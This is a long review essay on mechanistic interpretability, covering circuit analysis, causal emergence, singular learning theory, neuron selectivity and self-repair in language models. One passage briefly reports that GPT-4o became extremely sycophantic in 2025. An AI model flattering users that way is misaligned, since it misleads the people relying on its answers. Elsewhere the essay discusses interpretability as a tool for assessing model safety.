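Hendrycks and Hiscott see today's AI models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of components and many weak, nonlinear connections between them. Scientists who study other complex systems look for higher-level variables and for rules that connect them. Meteorologists forecast the weather using variables such as air pressure instead of tracking every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain what a person does by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

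The comparison with weather is a good reason to look for higher-level variables, but weather is easier to describe that way than a trained network. Air pressure is a useful summary because one nitrogen molecule behaves like any other. Training gives each neuron its own weights, so an average over neurons may lose the differences that matter. Biology is a closer comparison, and biologists study molecules and cells as well as whole animals.

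Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people can't fully explain their own decisions. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often can't say why, because too many small influences affected the choice. An AI model's decisions may likewise have no step-by-step explanation that a person could follow. This is possible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because researchers can inspect and alter a model's neurons, while drivers can't do this to their own.

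They also argue that a paragraph explaining a whole advanced model would be at least a billion times smaller than the model, since the model's weights fill terabytes and a paragraph of text takes up less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, engineers could probably build a much smaller model that did the same job.

This argues convincingly against a complete explanation that fits in a paragraph, but much less convincingly against explanations of single behaviours, because some behaviours compress far better than others. A language model has to handle some material that follows a short rule and some that doesn't. For example, a short rule for multiplication can replace a million-entry table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, but no such rule can replace a table of the world's capitals.

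Compression also loses edge cases, the unusual inputs where no simple rule gives the right answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider these essential for safety because risks often arise there. If an explanation correctly predicts a model's behavior on 99.9% of requests, and the model gets ten million requests a day, the explanation is wrong about 10,000 of them, which could include most of the dangerous ones. But higher-level descriptions have the same problem. A single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, so there is no reason to expect it to cover more of the exceptions.

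The last argument is the field's track record. Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, but the images are often too abstract to match any concept. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to have mattered most to a decision. In a 2020 paper that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, these maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so they can't have reflected much of what those layers had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a misleading neuron in the language model BERT, a partial circuit in DeepMind's Chinchilla, and Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

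The list mixes different kinds of method. A saliency map connects an output to parts of the input without describing any step in between, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether circuit analysis can work.

### Processes without a shortcut

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post about future AI systems, makes a more theoretical objection. It relies on computational irreducibility, a principle that *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* traces to Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if nobody can work out its result without carrying out the steps. The motion of the planets is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without working through its positions in between. Ecologists usually have no such shortcut for predicting what will happen when a new species invades a forest.

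The post argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings will plausibly be more like the forest. If so, the most efficient way to find out what the system will do in a new environment is to run it there, and no amount of detail about its circuits would give a faster answer. The post cites the Human Brain Project as a cautionary example. The project set out to simulate a brain from the bottom up at a cost of $1.6 billion and fell far short. Simpler models, such as those of game theory, might still reliably predict the system's behaviour, but only a few broad features of it.

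One commenter replied that broad predictions are often what people need, and that they can make them by understanding a system's internals. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's exact chess moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it searches and evaluates positions could predict that it will win. To see why, suppose a program doubles its current number at each step and then adds an even number chosen by some very complicated rule. There may be no way to find the thousandth result without running all thousand steps, but anyone who has read the code knows that it will be even.

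The post also gives no proof that AI systems are irreducible, only an analogy with ecosystems. Even an irreducible process can be explained after the fact. The ecologists quoted in the post say that people can often take apart an ecosystem's behaviour and explain it in hindsight. Much circuit research has this more modest aim, with researchers running the model first and then looking for the steps that led to the output.

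### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what standard methods reveal about a complex system when researchers have complete access to it. They chose a machine that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game console. Other researchers had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and used this map to build a simulation accurate enough to run games.

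Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still reached its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of a further 186 stopped only one.

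Those 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and a game fails if it needs the damaged circuit while starting up. No transistor is specialised for a game, though a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game depended on, but not what those transistors did.

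Recording single transistors was also misleading. Some switched on much more often when the most recent pixel on the screen had a particular brightness. In neuroscience, this would suggest a cell that detects brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that their example transistors had no direct connection to the pixel's brightness.

The results so far support Hendrycks and Hiscott, but the methods that looked at larger areas or the whole chip didn't explain it either. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions identified some connections correctly and missed others. In Pitfall, for example, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers, small memory stores.

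Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Some of these patterns closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are important variables in the chip, and the transistors as a group encoded them, but finding them revealed little about how the chip carries out an instruction.

An engineer's explanation of the chip moves between levels. The chip reads an instruction, the instruction activates an adder, the adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording think they would have got further if they had known to look for adders, or if they could have controlled which code the chip was running. Researchers who study language models have this kind of control. They can choose two prompts that differ in a single respect, as in activation patching, instead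 of comparing whole games. But a trained network may lack the neat modules that engineers built into the chip, so the right hypotheses could be harder to guess.

### Starting with higher-level variables

Hendrycks and Hiscott propose instead to choose properties that matter for safety, such as honesty, and to measure and change them directly in the model's activity. Their main example is representation engineering. In support, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation between components matters more than any component alone. A simpler explanation is that each layer adds its output to a shared stream, so the other layers still work when one is gone. The observation shows that a model can tolerate the loss of a layer, but it does not establish how best to describe the remaining layers.

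The harder problem is choosing higher-level variables that predict the system's behavior without lower-level details, as Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence. Combining many detailed states into fewer, broader ones is called coarse-graining, and most ways of doing it are useless.

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a way to score the options in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). Their score, effective information, measures how much difference the present state of a system makes to its next state:

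EI = average over starting states i of Σⱼ p(i→j) × log₂( p(i→j) / q(j) )

Here p(i→j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and q(j) is the probability of ending in j when every starting state is equally likely. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives an example with four states. From any of the first three, the system moves at random to one of those three, with equal chances. From the fourth it always stays where it is. Each state is then equally likely as an end point, so q is 1/4 throughout. For each of the first three starting states, the sum is log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. For the fourth it is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

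(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

Merging the first three states into one leaves two states, and the system always stays in whichever one it starts in. Each contributes log₂ 2, so the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the shorter description has stronger causal relationships than the full one. Hoel and colleagues call this causal emergence. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) compares the merging to an error-correcting code, which gets more information through a noisy channel by making better use of its inputs.

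Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objected that the comparison changes the starting conditions halfway through. When all four detailed states are equally likely, the system starts in the merged state three-quarters of the time, but the calculation for the summary gives the merged state a probability of one half. If one keeps three-quarters and one-quarter, the summary's score is

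0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 0.81 bits

which is exactly the score of the full description. One can also equalise them the other way. If the fourth state has a starting probability of one half and the others have one-sixth each, the full description also scores 1 bit. In this example, the whole gain comes from the change of distribution. Aaronson adds that someone who knows the detailed state can always work out the merged one, so the full description can never be worse for prediction.

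In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replied that matching the distributions has absurd results. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, one would have to count how many arrangements of atoms correspond to "up" and how many to "down", whereas an experimenter would try both positions equally often. This is a fair defence of the measure as a description of what happens when people intervene at a given level. It doesn't show that the higher level contains information missing from the lower one, but Hoel doesn't need that claim, since he accepts that the lower level determines everything about the higher.

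*Causal Emergence* (2022) also raises the problem that maximising effective information can merge states with quite different effects. The authors compare this to an experiment on total cholesterol. If two types of cholesterol had opposite effects on the heart, the result of raising the total would depend on the mixture. Hoel's method fixes the mixture by giving every detailed state in a group equal weight, but the system itself may not justify that choice.

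Later work defends causal emergence in two ways. *Consilience in Causation* reports that it appears with more than a dozen other measures of causation, so it isn't specific to effective information. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, builds the theory on two simpler ideas: how reliably a cause produces its effect, and how far the effect depends on that particular cause. The new theory also gives credit to several levels instead of picking a single best one.

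However, it still treats all states at a level as equally likely. One of its scores amounts to dividing effective information by the largest value possible for that number of states. In the four-state example, this gives 0.81/2, or 0.41, for the full description and 1 for the summary. With Aaronson's matched distribution, the summary would still score higher, at 0.81, but only because the same 0.81 bits are a larger share of the maximum for two states.

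The method is also hard to apply to a neural network. Even 100 neurons that could only be on or off would have about 10³⁰ joint states, far too many to list in a table of transitions. Researchers would first have to propose a small set of variables, and the score could then help compare that set with others.

### The shape of the loss around a trained network

Researchers can already estimate one property of a whole language model using singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The property is how many different settings of the network's weights would work about as well as the trained ones, and estimating it does not require knowing what any neuron does.

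The central quantity in singular learning theory is the local learning coefficient, λ. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) define it using the region of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the trained setting's loss. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε^λ.

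Two networks with the same number of weights can have different values of λ. In a network with two weights, let u and v be the changes in the weights from their trained values. If the extra loss is u² + v², the region where it is below ε is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the extra loss is (u + v)², the data constrain only the sum of the weights, because an equal decrease in v cancels any increase in u. The region is then a strip whose area is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller but the strip's area only ten times smaller.

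The coefficient matters because of a formula for the free energy, a score that says how strongly Bayesian learning favours a solution. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data come in. For n training examples, leaving out smaller terms,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss of the solution. Lower free energy means higher probability. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ wins, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as a preference for simpler solutions.

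Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 100. With 10,000 examples, choosing the complicated solution lowers the first term by 100 but raises the second by 829, so the simple one is far more probable. With a million examples, it lowers the first term by 10,000 and raises the second by only about 1,243. The complicated solution becomes the more probable one at about 104,000 examples. The theory predicts that learning can move abruptly from one kind of solution to another, even when the amount of data grows steadily. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating, so researchers have to test whether real training follows the same pattern.

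To estimate λ, they make many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. They then average the increase in loss and multiply it by the strength of that preference. Each direction in which the loss rises as a simple parabola adds 1/2 to the estimate, however steep the parabola is, because the random changes are smaller in steeper directions. The estimate therefore reflects the number of constrained directions.

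Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate through the training of small transformers. Its rises and falls divided training into stages that matched changes in the models' abilities. Their language model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer common sequences, and then formed an induction circuit, which continues a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. The researchers could tell when new mechanisms formed from a single number for the whole model, but they still had to examine its internal parts to identify them.

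Ji and colleagues tested the connection in a larger model, Pythia-1B, on the task of closing nested brackets correctly. They identified a five-stage circuit by intervention alone. Then, for each of the 154 copies of the model saved during training, they measured how sharply its predictions changed when they altered the weights of each of its 144 attention heads and MLP layers. Changes in this sensitivity had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the task depended on the component.

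Much of that agreement came from a trend shared across the model, so the sensitivity is better evidence that something is changing than of where the change is happening. A count of constrained directions did carry information about individual components, but it did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ at this size. The method's random changes moved each weight by several times its own magnitude and altered the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. Stronger restrictions kept the changes small, but then the estimate reflected the restrictions rather than the model. Results from small transformers may therefore not carry over to large ones without better estimates.

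### Susceptibilities

A single coefficient can't show which patterns in the text a model has learned. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that works on singular learning theory, try to identify these patterns by measuring how the model would respond to slightly different training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to shining light of many frequencies on a molecule and working out its structure from the frequencies it absorbs.

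For one token in its context, they proceed as follows:

1. Make many small random changes to the trained weights, as when estimating λ.
2. For each change, record a number that measures the behaviour of one attention head.
3. Record how much worse the model predicts the chosen token than it predicts text on average.
4. Calculate how the two numbers vary together, and reverse the sign.

In symbols, the susceptibility of head C to token y in context x is

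χ = −Cov( φ_C, ℓ_xy − L )

where φ_C is the number for the head, ℓ_xy is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss. If φ_C takes the values −1, 0 and 1 while the loss difference takes the values 0.2, 0 and −0.2, then χ is about 0.13. If the two varied independently, it would be zero. Up to a constant, χ is also the rate at which φ_C would change if the token became slightly more common in that context in the data, so nobody has to retrain the model to find out.

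Repeating this for every head gives each token a profile of numbers. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar profiles. In earlier experiments on an attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters, the group linked text that repeats an earlier sequence to the heads of the induction circuit. The responses to such patterns started small and grew during training.

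Gordon and colleagues computed profiles for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters that they could interpret. One contained words that begin sentences, and another contained exponents in mathematical expressions. Full stops used as decimal points were in a different cluster from those that ended statements after a variable. So the clusters depend on a token's role as well as which token it is. Many of the clusters remained coherent in larger models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

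Half of the clusters matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on the larger Pythia-70M. This agreement is useful because the two methods work differently, one by changing weights and the other by splitting up activations. The unmatched half could be patterns that the autoencoders missed, groupings peculiar to the clustering method, or a result of comparing different models. The clusters show which tokens the model treats alike, but not what computation it performs on them. Although the method starts from the whole trained model's response, it records that response head by head, so it already depends on a division into parts.

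### The parts as a route to the whole

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers need not choose between studying mechanisms and studying the whole system. They hold that understanding a whole system means knowing its functional organisation: which components matter, what they do, and how they work together. Biologists learn this by taking a process apart, assigning functions to the parts, and testing whether the parts produce the process when put back together.

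Their best example is a curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata, Olah and colleagues traced its circuit across five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Early neurons respond to small striped patches, later ones combine these into lines and simple curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. The researchers then used this description to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is a strong test because a description that left out an essential step would probably have produced a detector that didn't work.

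The work on curve detection also answers part of the argument from size, since a few sentences described what 50,000 parameters were doing. Kästner and Crook explain that similar neurons recur many times in a network, so researchers don't have to examine every parameter separately. But curve detection is an early step in an old image classifier, and one would expect a short rule to describe it. The result doesn't show that a model's knowledge of history or its social judgement would be as easy to compress.

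A second example is a failure in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP could mistake an apple for another object if the apple had a label with that object's name on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. Studying the parts helped researchers understand an edge case, the kind of input that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect explanations to miss.

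*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written three months after their essay, responds to several of the same doubts. Potts answers the claim that networks are too complex to understand by saying that people designed and built them and that they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists have neither advantage but haven't given up. He answers the complaint that the research has produced nothing useful with cases where it improved models. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for looking inside an image classifier to build a better one. The discovery of induction circuits later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer.

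These cases contradict the claim that returns have been close to zero. But Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis of how networks learn and behave, and some of his other examples fit that definition better than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind.

On safety, Potts largely agreed with the critics and wrote that he had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. As far as the public knows, the company fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions, without finding a circuit. To assess a model's risks himself, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, while investing in interpretability for when such tests are no longer enough.

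### The track record since May 2025

Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that no finding had stood the test of time was already doubtful in May 2025 and is now out of date. Lindsey and colleagues had published the Dallas experiment two months before the essay, which doesn't discuss it. Arora and colleagues have since reproduced the experiment's main finding with neurons in another model. A result that holds in a different model and with a different method is the sort of evidence that Hendrycks and Hiscott said was missing.

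Their complaint about labour is also much weaker now. They cited a circuit that had taken months to find, whereas RelP picks out the important neurons automatically. People still have to interpret these neurons, but AI agents can write and test many of the descriptions. Measurements by Tigges and colleagues also weaken the objection that neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

The worry about edge cases has held up better, and some of the evidence for it comes from researchers who study mechanisms. The small bracket circuit of Bushnaq and colleagues passed an ordinary test but failed the adversarial one, showing how much a short explanation can leave out.

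## Whether parts have stable jobs

The 14-piece circuit for the closing bracket worked until researchers disturbed the rest of the model. Any account of a network in terms of its parts could fail in a similar way, because it assumes that a part does much the same thing from one input to the next and that removing the part shows what it did. Researchers were already testing both assumptions on image classifiers in 2018.

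### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units with an obvious preference matter more than others. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet collection. A unit was a neuron or, in the two larger networks, a filter that looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image. For each unit they calculated

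selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only for trucks scores 1. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured the damage to the network's performance.

In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by removing it. In the ten-class network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. Networks that did better on new images also relied less on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods built around highly selective units might be misleading.

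But their index measures selectivity for classes, not for features. A unit that detects wheels would respond to both cars and trucks and get a low score, yet both classes might depend on it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not extend to such units. Removing units one at a time is another weakness. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units but found that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed several together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives redundancy as a possible reason, since removing one of several similar units may do little harm.

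Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, reached a different result by looking at one class at a time. They studied a classifier for 365 kinds of scene and labelled each unit by comparing the image regions where it was most active with the outlines of objects, parts, materials and colours. The four units in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, while keeping only those 20 of the layer's 512 units left it at 77.7%.

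The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. A measure of overall performance, like the one Morcos and colleagues used, would hardly change, even though the network could barely recognise ski resorts any more. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that mattered to many classes were the ones that best matched recognisable concepts, and an index of class selectivity would tend to underrate these units.

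They also tested units in networks that generate images. Switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area from pictures of churches and revealed the buildings behind. Switching on 20 door units could put a door where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. These units had recognisable jobs, but their effect depended on what the rest of the network was generating.

### The same neuron on different texts

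The text that researchers choose to run through a language model can determine what they find. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these collections alone would have seemed enough to label the neuron confidently.

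This is the misleading neuron that Hendrycks and Hiscott cited, and it was not unusual. The researchers examined 25 neurons using four collections of text. Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets but only 14% of the random sets. The patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

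Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. Similar sentences lie close together in activation space, and the four collections occupy different regions of it. Within each collection, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore resemble one another, but their subject will differ from one collection to the next.

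This is weaker evidence against single neurons than it may seem. The "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not hidden units in an MLP layer, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions.

Some of the meaning also carried over between collections. The researchers checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. About 6% of word-neuron pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% expected if the two collections were unrelated.

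Neurons defined by their output may be more consistent, as *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues for neurons that promote a particular next token. The texts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied corpus. Similarly, the John neuron that Shone and Dunlap described promotes "John" in questions about both hacking and the Bible.

In November 2026, testingthewaters raised the problem of text selection for Goodfire's measurements, asking which prompts and documents the company had used. The post proposes testing the neurons on harder material:

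- sequences whose rule the model has to work out from the prompt
- strings of random words
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

It also suggests a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

The post reports no such tests, so it identifies a gap rather than a failure. Tigges and colleagues' method is partly protected against the BERT problem because it groups the computations a neuron takes part in, not only the sentences that activate it. This could reveal a neuron that does one job in novels and another in encyclopedias. But no method of grouping can find a job that a neuron does only during jailbreaks if the text contains no jailbreaks.

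### How a backup hides a part's importance

Even a part with one clear job can look unimportant when researchers remove it. Suppose that head A supplies the right answer, which is worth 1 point, and that head B becomes active only if A fails. Removing A costs 0.2, because B makes up the other 0.8. Removing B costs nothing, because A is still working. Removing both costs 1. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would find a total effect of 0.2 and miss four-fifths of it. The missing part is the interaction between the heads:

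interaction = (cost of removing both) − (cost of removing A) − (cost of removing B)

= 1 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.8

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. It can create a gap between two measures of a head's importance that ought to be similar. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer while everything else stays the same, which is 1 for head A. Its total effect is how much the answer changes when the head is removed and later parts can respond, which is only 0.2 for head A. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the difference between the two effects, which is 0.8 for head A.

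### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first saw self-repair in the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. When they fixed every head outside the circuit at its average, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for "Mary" over "John".

The researchers then switched off the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads were now supplying the name, and the researchers selected the eight with the largest effect. In the intact model, only four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two mainly copied "John".

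Whether a part's job is stable can also depend on how one describes the job. In this circuit, induction heads provide information about where "John" first appeared, which later heads use to avoid that name. Induction heads normally copy what came after the earlier occurrence, so "finds the earlier occurrence" describes them in both cases, while "copies the next word" describes only their usual behavior.

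Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and so trains the network to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. When they replaced the output of a layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

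Part of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally push down the leading answer. When that answer was weaker, these layers pushed it down less. McGrath and colleagues note that such layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because they respond to the model's own computation.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, even when they removed a single head. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal.

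The final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, may have produced 30% of the repair. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the removed head supplied 0.5. If the rescaling makes the remaining 9.5 larger by 2%, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5, or 9.69. The logit has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

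### Is the repair there all along?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with model size, using the Mary-and-John task and six Pythia models trained on the same data. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads would normally contribute 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the whole loss. The largest, with 12 billion, did not recover about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits.

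Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the answer's logit. In the smallest model, they lowered it by about 25% of the usual logit gap between the right name and the wrong one, compared with about 5% in the largest. These heads suppress the answer less when the signal for it weakens, and the smallest model had more suppression to lose.

If this trend continues, removing single heads could be more informative in large models than in the small ones where researchers discovered the problem. But the result comes from one simple task, and the largest Pythia model is far smaller than today's leading models. Size probably isn't the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found 70% repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, though on a different task and after removing whole layers.

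Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair is an effect already present in the intact model. They describe the contribution of a later neuron or head by

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from an earlier part. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. The other two numbers, own and γ, stay fixed. Suppose a neuron has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5. It normally contributes −0.3, which works against the answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes 0.2, so an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a neuron a counterweight.

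The researchers tested this by having four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers weakened or reversed the signal from these neurons and measured the response of 81 later neurons and other directions. The response had a clear slope for 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2's name circuit, the test could be used on ten heads, and seven of them followed the rule, all as counterweights.

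A single ablation gives only one data point, so it can't distinguish this account from one in which backups switch on. Running head A at half strength would help. If B responds in proportion, it should supply 0.4 of the answer, but if it has a threshold, it may still supply nothing. The evidence for proportional responses is good within the range Ahmad and colleagues tested, although they had selected candidates whose outputs favoured or opposed words such as "true". The response also levels off when the signal goes beyond full reversal. If the account holds more widely, parts have stable jobs, but researchers may have to describe some of those jobs as responses to other parts rather than to the text.

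*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar corrections in ordinary runs. In five of seven open model families, many layers cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite in direction. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. So a feature that appears in one layer's output may largely disappear in the next. This can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern.

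Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports it in a vision model, where it depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

### Testing parts together

The obvious remedy is to remove several parts at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the heads of GPT-2's name circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 logits to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately. The backups already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

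Joint ablation soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A model with 400,000 neurons has about 80 billion pairs. Testing pairs may not be enough. If any one of three heads can supply the answer alone, removing one or two of them doesn't affect the answer, and only removing all three reveals what they do.

Wang and colleagues met this problem when they checked whether their circuit was complete. They wanted the circuit and the full model to respond alike when any subset of the circuit's parts was removed from both. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads revealed no serious gap between the circuit and the model, but a search that built up bad subsets one part at a time found a gap as large as 87% of the model's original score.

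Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed when the main part is already known. They remove that part, then measure how much the effect of removing each of the other heads grows. For head B in the example, the effect grows from 0 to 0.8. This takes only two runs per candidate on each prompt, and the growth includes the candidate's interactions with every combination of the removed parts.

The method scored 0.94 at picking out GPT-2's documented backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Results for other circuits were less clear. Across 12 tests, the growth had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measure of how much each head repaired.

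Interaction indices are a more general approach that builds on the Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over every possible order of removal. Removing A lowers performance by 0.2 if it goes first and by 1 if it goes second, so its value is 0.6. Removing B lowers performance by 0 or 0.8, so its value is 0.4. The two values add up to 1, the effect of removing both parts, but they would be the same if A and B worked independently and contributed those amounts. An interaction index adds a separate number for the pair, here 0.8. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives a practical example from a model that matches pictures with text, where values for single patches of text and image fail to capture how the patches combine.

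A full account of the interactions among d parts has 2ᵈ terms, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) notes that researchers have therefore turned to interactions among small groups. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that only a few interactions among the inputs to a language model matter in practice, which greatly reduces the computation needed for a good approximation. That finding concerns the input text, so it doesn't show that important interactions among attention heads or neurons are equally rare.

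Edge-level tests change a connection between parts instead of a whole part. Wang and colleagues' version, path patching, replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt, but only along chosen routes. In the example, suppose we cut A's route to the output but not its route to B. B still receives the signal that A is working, so it stays inactive and the cut causes the full 1-point drop. The test measures A's direct effect without removing B. But n parts can have up to n(n − 1)/2 direct connections, and many more routes through several parts.

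### The unit of analysis as a hypothesis

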